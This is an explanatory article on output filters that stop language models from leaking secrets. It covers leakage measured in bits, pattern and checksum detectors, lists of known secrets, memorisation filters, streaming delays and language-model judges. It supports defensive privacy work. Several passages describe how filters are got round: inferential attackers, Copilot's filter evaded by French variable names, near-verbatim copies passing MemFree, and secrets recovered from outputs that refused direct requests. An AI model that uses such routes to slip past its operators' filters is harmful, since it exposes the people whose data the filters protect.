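# Output filters for language models, and what can still be inferred from outputs that pass them

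## What an output filter protects and what counts as a leak

An output filter is a program that reads a language model's output before delivery, then passes it on, edits it or blocks it. Operators (the companies or agencies that run a model for others to use) install filters to stop abuse, catch false statements, keep a chatbot on its subject or protect secrets. A secret here is any information the operator wants to keep from a reader, such as a password, a customer's diagnosis or the share of patients in a dataset who have some disease.

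An output filter can find and remove a password that appears in a reply. It is harder to decide how to handle a reply that doesn't contain the password but makes it easier to guess. Whether such a reply leaks anything depends on the definition of a leak, and statisticians had worked one out decades before chatbot leaks became a concern.

### Where the filter sits

Software can intervene at several points between a user's message and the model's reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for a library of such checks, lists five kinds. Input checks validate or clean up the user's message before the model runs. Retrieval checks filter the documents that the system fetches for the model, dialog checks steer the conversation, and execution checks control the model's calls to outside tools. Output checks come last, after the model has written its reply and before the user sees it.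 Input and output checks are the most common. An input check can admit or reject a message, but it can also alter it, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* explains, in which case the model answers the altered version.

The model's own refusals are separate from the input and output filters. They result from its training and instructions, and they are ordinary text ("I can't share that") that goes through the output filter like any other reply. Anyone who evaluates a filter has to count refusals and blocks separately, or they will attribute the model's refusals, both correct and needless, to the filter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a guard called Jev, does this by giving every prompt one of four outcomes: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. In one configuration, Jev blocked 24 harmless prompts at input and the model refused only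 three more, so most of the needless refusals came from the filter. The count of model refusals can also be wrong. In the baseline run, a keyword detector recorded three refusals of harmless prompts, but one was actually a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

An input filter has to judge a request without knowing what the model will say. *Safe responses matter* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, identifies this as the root cause of over-refusal and proposes judging the response instead. Protecting secrets is a simpler reason to check the output. "Summarise my week for my manager" is an innocent request, but the summary might mention a hospital appointment, and only a check of the summary can detect that. The Jev study ran its second check only on replies whose prompts had scored in a middle range for harmfulness. That may be sensible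 for dangerous instructions, but it would leave replies to the most ordinary prompts unchecked for secrets.

### Where the secret is

The most immediate place for a secret is the context window, the text the model reads when it writes its output. This holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any documents the system has retrieved, and often user memories, which are notes about a user that the provider keeps between conversations. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that an assistant is of little use without such material, because it needs the calendar to arrange a meeting and the credentials to log in. Filtering is easier here because the operator usually has a copy of the secret and can give it to the filter to compare with the output.

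A secret in the training data can also be a fact rather than a string of characters. Membership inference targets the fact that a particular person's record was in the data, and property inference targets a fact about the dataset as a whole. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a medical study in which one group of participants has the disease and the other does not, so learning that someone is in the first group means learning their diagnosis.

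The last place is a database that the model queries through a tool. Each result enters the context window, but the operator wants to protect the rest of the database, which stays outside it. A filter that has access only to the current result may be unable to identify which other figures would reveal a protected record when combined with it.

### Disclosure and inference

Disclosure occurs when an output states the secret, verbatim or in paraphrase. Inference occurs when a reader becomes more certain of the secret from outputs, whether or not they state it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to force a forbidden output from the model, and either gets it or does not. An "inferential adversary" asks permitted questions and succeeds to the degree that the answers raise its confidence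 in a forbidden conclusion. The model in the paper's analysis has filters on both its inputs and its outputs, and the inferential adversary can succeed even when both filters work as intended.

Statistical agencies have long faced this problem because they publish tables about people to whom they have promised confidentiality. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure, which the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprinted for American agencies. Under this definition, a disclosure occurs if the published statistics make it possible to determine any characteristic of a person or firm more accurately than one could without them. The statistics don't have to reveal the exact value, and the person doesn't have to have taken part in the survey. Dalenius's "disclosure" therefore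 covers both disclosure and inference in the narrower senses above, which confuses people who read both literatures.

The committee's examples show how broad the definition is. In one table, all 30 recipients of a benefit in a county are black, which reveals the race of anyone known to receive the benefit there. In another, all four recipients in a county are between 65 and 69, which reveals their approximate ages. In a third, 230 of a county's 260 recipients have monthly incomes over $2,000, so guessing that any one recipient's income is above that amount would be right about 88% of the time. None of these tables includes names. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) distinguishes "identity disclosure", which links a record to a person, from "attribute disclosure", which reveals something new about a person. The first table causes only attribute disclosure.

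Nearly every useful publication discloses something by this broad standard, and the committee knew it. It warned against requiring zero risk, which would have ended a large proportion of the releases that agencies were then making. Later writers nevertheless turned the definition into the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can meet this goal.

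What a reader already knows can make it impossible to guarantee that an output reveals nothing about a person. Suppose I publish the average height of women in some country, and you happen to know that a colleague is five centimetres shorter than that average. You can now work out her height, whether or not anyone ever measured her. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes Dwork's response, which was to replace absolute guarantees with relative ones. Any given disclosure should be almost as likely whether or not the individual's data are in the database. Differential privacy builds on this idea by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of outputs.

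The same reasoning applies to a language model. If a secret affects the model's replies at all, the replies carry some information about it. A filter that allowed no inference about the secret would have to block a lot of harmless text, so the operator has to decide how much inference to tolerate and needs a way to measure it.

### Uncertainty in bits

A two-digit code has 100 possible values, from 00 to 99. If all are equally likely, the usual measure of a reader's uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, and log₂ 100 is about 6.64 bits. A yes-or-no answer that cuts the possibilities in half removes one bit.

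Suppose the code is 37 and the model writes, "The code is odd." Fifty values remain, and log₂ 50 is 5.64, so the sentence has removed one bit of the reader's uncertainty. The sentence contains no digit of the code, so a filter that searches for "37" will pass it. The reader's chance of guessing right has doubled, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50.

Other clues reveal more or less. "The code is not 42" removes just over a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty, while "Both digits are odd" leaves 25 values and removes two bits. A hint about whether the code is odd or even still removes about half a bit on average if it is right only nine times in ten. Disclosing the code removes all 6.64 bits.

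Fairoze and colleagues use the same 6.64 bits to mark no leakage in their experiments, and their results show why refusals are a poor substitute for this measure. They asked each of eight models directly for a secret code, using five requests and four different secrets, and the models refused all 160 times. But they also trained a decoder, a statistical model that learns to guess the secret from a particular model's outputs. For some of the models, it recovered two-digit codes with near-perfect accuracy from replies to harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers.

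### True positives, false positives and advantage

Many secrets are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain memory was in the context when the model wrote an email. A test for leakage flags the emails that appear to have been written with the memory in context. Its true positive rate is the share it flags of the emails that were written with the memory, and its false positive rate is the share it flags of those written without it. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags every email has a perfect true positive rate. The test's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

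Fairoze and colleagues compared two tests on text by Claude Opus 4.6: a decoder and a linguistic judge, which is a language model that classifies whether a text reveals the memory. The table gives both tests' rates per 1,000 outputs of each kind. The decoder's false positives were calculated by subtraction.

| Test | Flagged, of 1,000 with the memory in context | Flagged, of 1,000 without it | True positive rate | False positive rate | Advantage |
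|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic judge | 82 | 24 | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |
| Decoder | 638 | 319 | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |

The measure comes from a guessing game that Yeom and colleagues set up for membership inference. The attacker receives, with equal probability, a record from the training data or one from the general population, and has to say which. The advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. The attacker is right with probability ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, so the advantage equals TPR − FPR. Random guessing gives an advantage of zero. At the rates in the table above, the decoder would be right in about 66% of rounds and the judge in about 53%.

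However, advantage can make a test look better than it is. The decoder achieves its score while raising false alarms on nearly a third of innocent outputs. At the judge's false positive rate of 2.4%, it catches 14.0% of real cases and the judge catches 8.2%, so it is still better, but by much less than its advantage suggests. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports a similar result on one dataset, where an attack had an advantage of about 0.27 but only around 58% of the records it flagged were members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing would give 50%.

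Real traffic is seldom so evenly divided. If one output in a hundred had the memory behind it, the decoder would correctly flag about 64 of every 10,000 outputs and wrongly flag about 3,160. The decoder's result is still evidence that information is getting out, but the decoder would be useless for deciding which replies to block.

### What to settle before choosing a filter

An output filter needs a testable definition of what a reader must not learn, which an instruction such as "be discreet" does not provide. Fairoze and colleagues define it as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the context. A secret with more possible values breaks down into several such questions (seven are enough for the two-digit code). The definition also determines how good a filter can be. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can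 block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. "The reply must not contain 37" is such a policy. A policy that the reply must not help anyone to guess the code can't be checked from the reply alone, because the same reply helps some people more than others.

So what counts as a leak depends on the reader. Someone who already knows that the code is either 37 or 42 learns all of it from "The code is odd." The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives the example of a county where two people receive a benefit and the published average payment is $70. An outsider cannot tell what either person receives, but each recipient can find the other's payment by subtracting their own from $140. When an assistant writes emails, the user may be entitled to see everything in the memory file and the email's recipient almost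 none of it, so a single rule for both will be too strict for the user or too loose for the recipient.

Leakage also depends on how many outputs a reader can collect. The committee gave a hypothetical example in which one table shows that five companies in an industry have total sales of $200 million, and another shows that four of them have sales of $150 million. Each figure is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the fifth company's sales are $50 million. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure leakage over a whole series of exchanges, and they note that an attacker may spread these across separate conversations. A filter that checks each reply without a record of what the same reader has already received cannot detect this kind of leak.

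## Matching outputs against patterns and known secrets

The simplest way to find a secret stated in a reply is to search the reply for it. An operator who has a copy of the secret can search for the exact string, and one who knows only what kind of secret to expect, such as a card number, can search for its format. These searches take little compute, and when one of them blocks a reply, the operator can point to the characters that matched.

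Most published tests of such detectors concern personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and identity numbers. The usual metrics are recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of alarms that are real). Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is high only when both are high.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression describes the format of a string, such as "sixteen digits, with or without spaces between groups of four". The operator needs to know the secret's format but doesn't need a copy of the secret. The sixteen-digit expression also matches order numbers and tracking numbers of that length, so a filter should also test the checksum if the format includes one.

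Card numbers use the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. A number passes if these results and the remaining digits add up to a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use to test payment systems, the doubled digits are the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 2s. These add up to 22, and the other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. The total for 1234 5678 9012 3456 is 64, so it fails.

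Only one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the Luhn checksum used for payment cards, so checking it removes about 90% of the false alarms from numbers that merely look like card numbers. To tell a card number from an order number that happens to pass, a detector needs context, so many rule-based tools look for nearby words such as "card" or "payment" before raising an alarm.

Requiring a valid checksum can also let a leak through. Suppose a reply gives fifteen digits of a card number and an asterisk for the sixteenth. The filter has no complete number to validate, but a reader can work out the missing digit, because only one value makes the checksum total a multiple of 10. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector that flags anything the text presents as a card number, even if it fails the checksum, and leaves the validity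 check to a later stage.

Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, combines patterns with a language-processing model that finds names. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, Presidio scores a pattern match 0.85 or 1.0, depending on checksum validation, and the operator sets the minimum score for an alarm. The scores are rules of thumb, not probabilities, so a minimum of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of alarms will be real. The operator has to measure the error rates on real traffic.

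Published results for Presidio vary too much to replace this measurement. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a 400,000-document collection, Presidio's recall for Social Security numbers was 97%, compared with 93% for Google's detector, 77% for Amazon's and 70% for Microsoft's Azure service. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that Presidio still caught every Social Security number and IP address when tested on a different kind of dataset, although its recall across all types fell from 89% to 78%. But in *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio's F1 score was only 0.14 and it found none of the 23 card numbers.

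The scoring rules explain some of this. *PIIBench* counts a detection only if its start, end and type are exactly right, while *Mind the Gap* accepts any overlap with the right type. Made-up card numbers that fail the Luhn check may also have contributed. Results also depend on the subject of the text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found about three quarters of the personal data in transcripts of maths tutoring, but about three quarters of its detections were false because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers.

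Pattern matching works worst on incomplete disclosures. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial mentions, respectively. Presidio also found only 7% of "obfuscated" mentions, but this matters less for an output filter because the group includes placeholders such as "[NAME]" that disclose nothing.

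### Named-entity recognition

Names and addresses have no fixed format, so the next detector to add is a named-entity recogniser, a model that uses the surrounding words to label parts of a text as a person, an address, a date and so on. It needs training on labelled examples and finds only the types of information that its labels cover.

Privacy Filter is a model that detects private information in text, and anyone can download it and run it on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). It covers eight categories, including private names, account numbers and passwords. It gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means the token isn't private, and each category has four more, for the beginning, middle and end of a private passage and for a passage of a single token. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text. Operators can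 adjust this step to flag more text or less, but they can't change the categories without retraining the model.

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials, passwords or keys in new formats, and secrets split up by other characters. It may also remove harmless strings that resemble secrets, such as sample passwords. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), written by the developers of a competing model, reports that Privacy Filter found 64% to 67% of the personal data in a test on legal and medical text, but only about a quarter of its detections were correct. The competing model found 68% to 72%.

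A detector's choice of categories can matter more than its accuracy. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, including seven that none of its four detectors covered. The detectors covered addresses and phone numbers but couldn't distinguish a person's home address from an employer's.

To set thresholds, Hsu and Berlin ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and, for each type of PII, chose the lowest threshold that gave a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. They then measured recall on separate test sets. On one of these, their own model found 97.6% of card numbers, while two competitors found 68.5% and 56.8%. The 0.1% limit applies to each type separately, so a filter that looks for all twelve of the model's types could raise false alarms on up to 1.2% of conversations. Recall for card, Social Security and tax numbers was 100% in English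 but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

These figures depend on what the test counts as a disclosure. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the test data by their own definitions, and their model found 92% of Social Security numbers. The same outputs scored 24% under the original labels. Under those labels, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" counts as disclosing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. A detector with only the text can't determine whether the string is a passport number, but an operator with the number on file can check for a match.

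### Lists of known secrets

An operator who has the secrets can give the filter a list of them. The filter converts the list and the reply to a standard form, for example by lowercasing them and removing spaces and hyphens, then searches the reply for each entry. This works for secrets with no recognisable format, such as a project's code name.

The list of known secrets is a new copy of every secret, and someone could steal it. The filter can store hashes instead. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that is easy to compute from a string but hard to turn back into it. To check a reply, the filter hashes every stretch of text as long as one of the secrets and looks for the result in the list. Hashing alone doesn't protect short secrets. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so a thief could hash them all and compare the results with the list. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute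 without the key, prevents this as long as the operator keeps the key apart from the list.

For a list of known secrets, the threshold is the minimum length of an entry. A random password of twenty characters will almost never appear by chance, but a two-digit code such as 37 will appear in dates, prices and addresses. If every reply contained one random two-digit number, a search for 37 would wrongly block 1% of them, and a reader could infer the code from its absence in the remaining replies.

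A list also misses any secret that isn't on it, and any version of a secret that the standard form doesn't cover. A search for "37" misses "thirty-seven" unless the operator has added it too. An operator can list the likely variants of a password, but a diagnosis can be worded in too many ways to list.

### Planted markers and system prompts

Longer documents need a different approach, because a leak may involve only part of the text. If the operator can edit a document before the model reads it, one option is to plant a marker, a random string with no other purpose, and search replies for it. A marker of 16 hexadecimal characters has about 18 billion billion possible values, so it will practically never appear by accident, and the search needs no threshold. If every document has its own marker, a match also identifies the document that leaked. But a reply that summarises the document, or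 copies only the paragraph above the marker, will pass.

For a system prompt, the filter can instead measure how much of the prompt's text reappears in the reply. Suppose the prompt contains the rule "Never offer refunds above fifty pounds without a supervisor's approval." This ten-word rule contains six overlapping five-word sequences. The reply "I can't offer refunds above fifty pounds without a supervisor's approval" repeats five of them. The reply "A supervisor has to sign off any refund over £50" repeats none, although it discloses the same rule.

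Some overlap between a reply and the system prompt is legitimate, since system prompts often include opening hours or a returns policy that the model is supposed to quote. The operator can leave such passages out of the comparison, run the check on ordinary replies and set the limit above the overlap found in them. The filter should measure the longest copied passage as well as the copied share of the prompt, because two confidential lines are a tiny share of a ten-page prompt.

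These checks are worth having even if the prompt tells the model to keep its contents secret. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), a report for the security firm Quarkslab on a test of a company's support assistant, concludes that instructions in the prompt had not protected internal information and that only filtering the output would.

### Looking up training text

If the secrets are somewhere in the training data, the operator may not know which passages to protect. A filter can instead check whether the output copies any of the training text. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens, so it can find a copied sentence within an otherwise original reply.

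Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a method of this kind called MemFree. They tested it on models whose training data, a public collection called the Pile, contains about 800 gigabytes of text. Searching all of that for every token would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It works as follows:

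1. Start with a long row of zeros.
2. Put each training sequence through several hash functions, each of which converts it to a position in the row. Change the digits at those positions to 1.
3. To check a new sequence, compute its positions in the same way. If any of them still holds a 0, the sequence isn't in the set. If they all hold a 1, it probably is.

A small Bloom filter might have a row of ten digits, all starting at 0, and two hash functions that each map a phrase to a position. Adding "the cat sat" sets positions 2 and 7 to 1, and adding "on the mat" sets positions 4 and 7. The phrase "a dog ran" maps to positions 2 and 5, and position 5 is still 0, so the phrase isn't in the set. The phrase "my cat slept" maps to positions 2 and 4, which are both 1, so the filter reports a match although nobody added that phrase. A Bloom filter can therefore raise false alarms, but it never misses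 a sequence that someone has added.

To store N sequences with a false positive rate of p, a Bloom filter needs −N ln p / (ln 2)² bits. At a rate of 1%, that is about 9.6 bits per sequence, with seven hash functions. Ippolito and colleagues stored only the ten-token sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences. Storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

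MemFree runs while the model generates text, so it needs access to the model's next-token probabilities. It joins each proposed token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting sequence. If it finds a match, it sets that token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another. The main setting is the sequence length, n. If n is too low, MemFree blocks common phrases, but raising it lets short copied passages through. Even ten tokens can be too few for some kinds of text. In a set of reference summaries of American bills, 89% contained at least one sequence that MemFree would have blocked, often part of a law's title.

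As intended, MemFree cut the number of training passages that GPT-Neo reproduced word for word in tests from more than 12,000 to four. All four were too rare in the Pile, the training data, to be in the Bloom filter.

But the model could still produce near copies. When MemFree blocked the exact continuation, the model sometimes wrote "&" for "and" or changed the spacing or punctuation, then continued the memorised text. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an optional filter for matches of about 150 characters with public code. Copilot would not complete a well-known function in its original form, but it completed the function when the variable names were in French. In another test, a version of GPT-3 closely reproduced 30 of 42 open-source licences from their opening words, and still reproduced 25 when the opening was all in lower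 case.

Those results describe the models and the Copilot filter of 2022, but exact matching still has the same limits. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) notes that MemFree catches only exact matches and requires the training data, which most operators don't have. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) proposes a newer method to reduce copying and compares it with a version of MemFree that doesn't need the training data. This version retrieves the most relevant passage from a collection of protected texts and blocks only n-grams from that passage, with n between 3 and 10.

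A filter could catch more copies by allowing a few differences between the output and the original, but it is hard to decide how many to allow. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used a limit of five edits and found that some clearly memorised passages exceeded it because of punctuation and formatting alone.

The output check is still necessary when the sensitive text has been deleted before training. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even after researchers have removed the matching sequences from its training data. A match is therefore good evidence that the output contains the protected text, but weaker evidence that the model trained on it.

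### Secrets that straddle two chunks

Most chatbots display a reply in chunks while the model is still writing it. If the filter checks each chunk separately, it will miss a card number when one chunk ends with "4111 1111" and the next begins with "1111 1111". Even if it checks the two chunks together, the first half of the number is already on the reader's screen by the time the second half arrives.

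The filter can solve this by delaying the most recent text. The card number above has 19 characters, including spaces, so the filter should hold back the latest 18. When the last digit arrives, none of the number has been released, and the filter can still block all of it. In general, the filter should hold back one character fewer than the longest secret contains, and more if the secret could appear with extra spaces or hyphens.

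Named-entity recognisers need a longer delay, because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. "Jordan" could be a country or a person until the next chunk mentions "his phone number". At each stage of its processing, Privacy Filter uses up to 128 tokens on either side of a token, so its labels near the end of a chunk are provisional. MemFree checks every token, so chunk boundaries don't affect it, but it can act only on the tenth token of a copied sequence, and a short password could be on the screen by then. For highly sensitive secrets, it is safer to check the complete reply before showing any of it.

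### A comparison of four gatekeepers

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of detector, or "gatekeepers", on the same outputs. They put eleven types of synthetic personal data into the prompts of six models and then asked for the data, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step. They ran 100 trials per model for each data type in each condition. The models repeated the data in 52% of the direct trials and 86% of the step-by-step trials, where it could appear in the reasoning or in the answer. They counted a leak only if the full value reappeared, ignoring case and spaces, so they did not measure paraphrase.

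The gatekeepers that then checked the step-by-step outputs were a set of patterns, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a named-entity recogniser called GLiNER2, and a linguistic judge in two versions. The table shows their average scores across the six models. Macro F1 gives all eleven types equal weight. Risk-weighted F1 gives card and Social Security numbers nine times the weight of names and job titles, and three times the weight of data such as phone numbers.

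| Gatekeeper | Recall | Macro F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.414 | 0.472 | 0.632 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| Linguistic judge (o4-mini) | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| Linguistic judge (Claude Opus) | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.741 |

The average for patterns combines very different results for different types of data. The patterns caught all 251 leaked card numbers, all 544 email addresses and all 559 MAC addresses (which identify a device on a network), with no false alarms for the email or MAC addresses. They caught none of the 584 leaked names, and no job titles or company names. They found only about a third of the Social Security numbers, probably because the rule required hyphens and many of the numbers had none. An operator could fix that by improving the rule, but no rule of this kind will find names.

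GLiNER2's recall is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The summary gives 0.560, but the detailed results for each type average about 0.96. These results also suggest that GLiNER2 achieved high recall partly by flagging almost everything. In the card number trials, only one of DeepSeek-R1's 100 outputs contained the number. GLiNER2 caught it, but its F1 score of 0.020 implies that it also flagged nearly all of the other 99.

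No gatekeeper was best for every model. The Claude Opus judge had a risk-weighted F1 above 0.99 on outputs from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.256 on those from DeepSeek-R1, where the patterns scored highest, at 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods and choosing them to suit the model. Their test was easier than real use in one respect, since GLiNER2 and the judges were given the type of data to look for in each output.

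### Why most alarms can be false

Most of the outputs in that comparison contained a leak. When leaks are rare, even a detector far more accurate than Fairoze and colleagues' decoder produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter checks a million outputs, of which 100 contain a real leak. With a recall of 95%, it catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 outputs without a leak. Only 95 / (95 + 5,000) of the alarms, or just under 2%, are real.

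A false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit Hsu and Berlin used for each type, would raise that share to about 9%. The rate would have to fall below 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. A search for a long password or a planted marker can easily achieve this, because such strings almost never occur by chance, but a named-entity recogniser probably can't without missing many more leaks.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the filter only masks a few digits, most users will hardly notice. If a person spends a minute reviewing each alarm, the work will take about 83 hours. One way to reduce the work is to run a fast detector on everything and a slower, more accurate check only on what it flags. Hsu and Berlin designed their model to be the fast detector, and it takes about 20 milliseconds per message on a single graphics processor. The slower check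 then processes about 5,100 outputs instead of a million. It can't catch the five leaks that the first detector missed, so the first detector's threshold should be low enough to catch nearly everything, even if that causes more false alarms.

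## Judging whether an output implies the secret

A reply can reveal a diagnosis without containing any word that a list or pattern would match. To catch such a reply, a filter needs to assess the meaning of the text, using either a trained classifier or a language model as a judge.

### Classifiers and judges

A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled, for example as "reveals a health condition" or "reveals nothing", and gives each new reply a probability for each label. It is fast, but its labels are fixed and it usually doesn't receive the secret. A ready-made classifier may also have learned to detect something else. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested two safety classifiers on replies containing "semantic sensitive information", which is sensitive because of its meaning and has no fixed format. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score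 of 0.01, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.17.

A linguistic judge is a general language model with written instructions, so the operator can change what it checks for by editing the prompt. It needs the output, the secret, the task (including who will receive the output) and a rule about what that recipient may learn. Without the task and the rule, it can't tell that a sentence is acceptable in a letter to a doctor but not in a letter to a landlord.

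A plain yes or no from the judge is hard to act on. The judge that Suleymanov and colleagues used answers yes or no for each category of sensitive information, quotes the passages responsible and rates their severity from 1 to 3. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of how much someone's writing reveals about them, includes a prompt that requires a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a short reason. Under that prompt, the model must answer "Unknown" if the text doesn't support an inference, and must not guess from stereotypes. Quotations are especially useful because ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words are in the reply before anyone edits them. The judge's reasons may restate the secret, so its logs need as much protection as the original data.

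An operator can also withhold the secret from the judge and have it guess facts about the person from the reply. This puts the judge closer to the position of a real reader. If it were told that the user has diabetes, it might treat any mention of skipping dessert as a leak. Some guesses will be right by luck, so the operator needs to compare the results with those for replies written without the secret.

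### A worked example

Suppose a clinic's chatbot can read the staff calendar, which records that Dana Reid, the physiotherapist at the Ashcombe branch, is having kidney dialysis. A patient asks why there are so few appointments, and the chatbot writes:

> Our only physiotherapist in Ashcombe is away on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings until March, while she has treatment at the hospital. To rebook, call 01632 960147.

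The pattern detector has a rule for phone numbers and a list of known secrets that includes "Dana Reid", "dialysis" and "kidney". The judge receives the reply, the calendar entry, the patient's question and the rule "Patients may learn when staff are available, but not why they are away."

| Part of the reply | Pattern detector | Linguistic judge |
|---|---|---|
| "01632 960147" | Flags a phone number | Passes it, because it is the clinic's public number |
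| "Our only physiotherapist in Ashcombe" | Passes it | Flags it, because only one person fits |
| "while she has treatment at the hospital" | Passes it | Flags it, because it gives the reason for her absence |

The pattern detector raises one alarm, which is a false positive. A named-entity recogniser would also flag "Ashcombe", which is also public. The judge detects the leak, and the filter could replace the first sentence with "The Ashcombe branch has no physiotherapy appointments on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings until March."

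The new sentence obeys the rule, and most patients will learn nothing about Dana Reid's health from it. But three sessions a week is a common dialysis schedule, so a patient who works on a dialysis ward and has heard that she is ill might still guess her condition. The judge can't predict whether such a patient will read the reply, and the clinic can't hide the schedule from people who need to book.

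### Contextual integrity and the CIMemories benchmark

The clinic's rule is an example of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on people's social roles, the purpose and the norms that apply (*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, 2026), rather than on a division of information into public and private. Dana Reid's diagnosis can properly go from her doctor to a specialist, but not from her employer to a patient.

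Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, turned this theory into a test of assistants that remember facts about their users. It works as follows:

1. A language model invents ten users, with an average of 147 facts each. The facts cover nine areas of life, including health, finance and legal matters.
2. Each user has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan from a bank officer or explaining symptoms to an emergency room.
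3. GPT-5 labels each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It does this in three roles, from someone who guards their privacy closely to someone unconcerned about it, and ten times in each role. Only unanimous labels count.
4. The model under test receives all the user's facts and writes the message for each task five times.
5. A linguistic judge, DeepSeek-R1, lists the facts that each message reveals.

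The benchmark has two scores. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the messages include. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed in at least one of the five versions, in a task where it should have withheld them. An evaluation of a filter needs both scores, because a model that writes nothing has no violations.

GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate of the eight models, 14.8%, but it also had the lowest completeness (the share of necessary facts included), 43.9%. Qwen-3 32B had a completeness of 57.6% and a violation rate of 69.1%. GPT-5 had a completeness of 56.6% and a violation rate of 25.1%.

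These violation rates are high partly because revealing a fact even once counts as a violation. If a model has a 5% chance of revealing a fact in each message it writes, the chance of revealing it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task. It rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and to 25.1% with five versions of each message. An operator who tests a filter on one reply per task will therefore underestimate what a regular user's assistant eventually discloses.

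Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, along with 14% of those it should not have received. One message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld work bonus of $3,500. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several users, similarly found that private details were much harder to suppress when they seemed relevant to the task. A test set for a judge should therefore include plenty of details close to the subject of the message.

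For many secrets, the rule must also specify how much detail is acceptable. A recipient might be entitled to know which country a user lives in, but not which city. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests this kind of rule by varying the permitted level of detail for a person's location, occupation, age, and race or ethnicity.

The CIMemories scores describe models from 2025, and training can improve on them. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training the small model Qwen3-4B for contextual integrity reduced its violation rate after 48 tasks from about 26% to below 5%.

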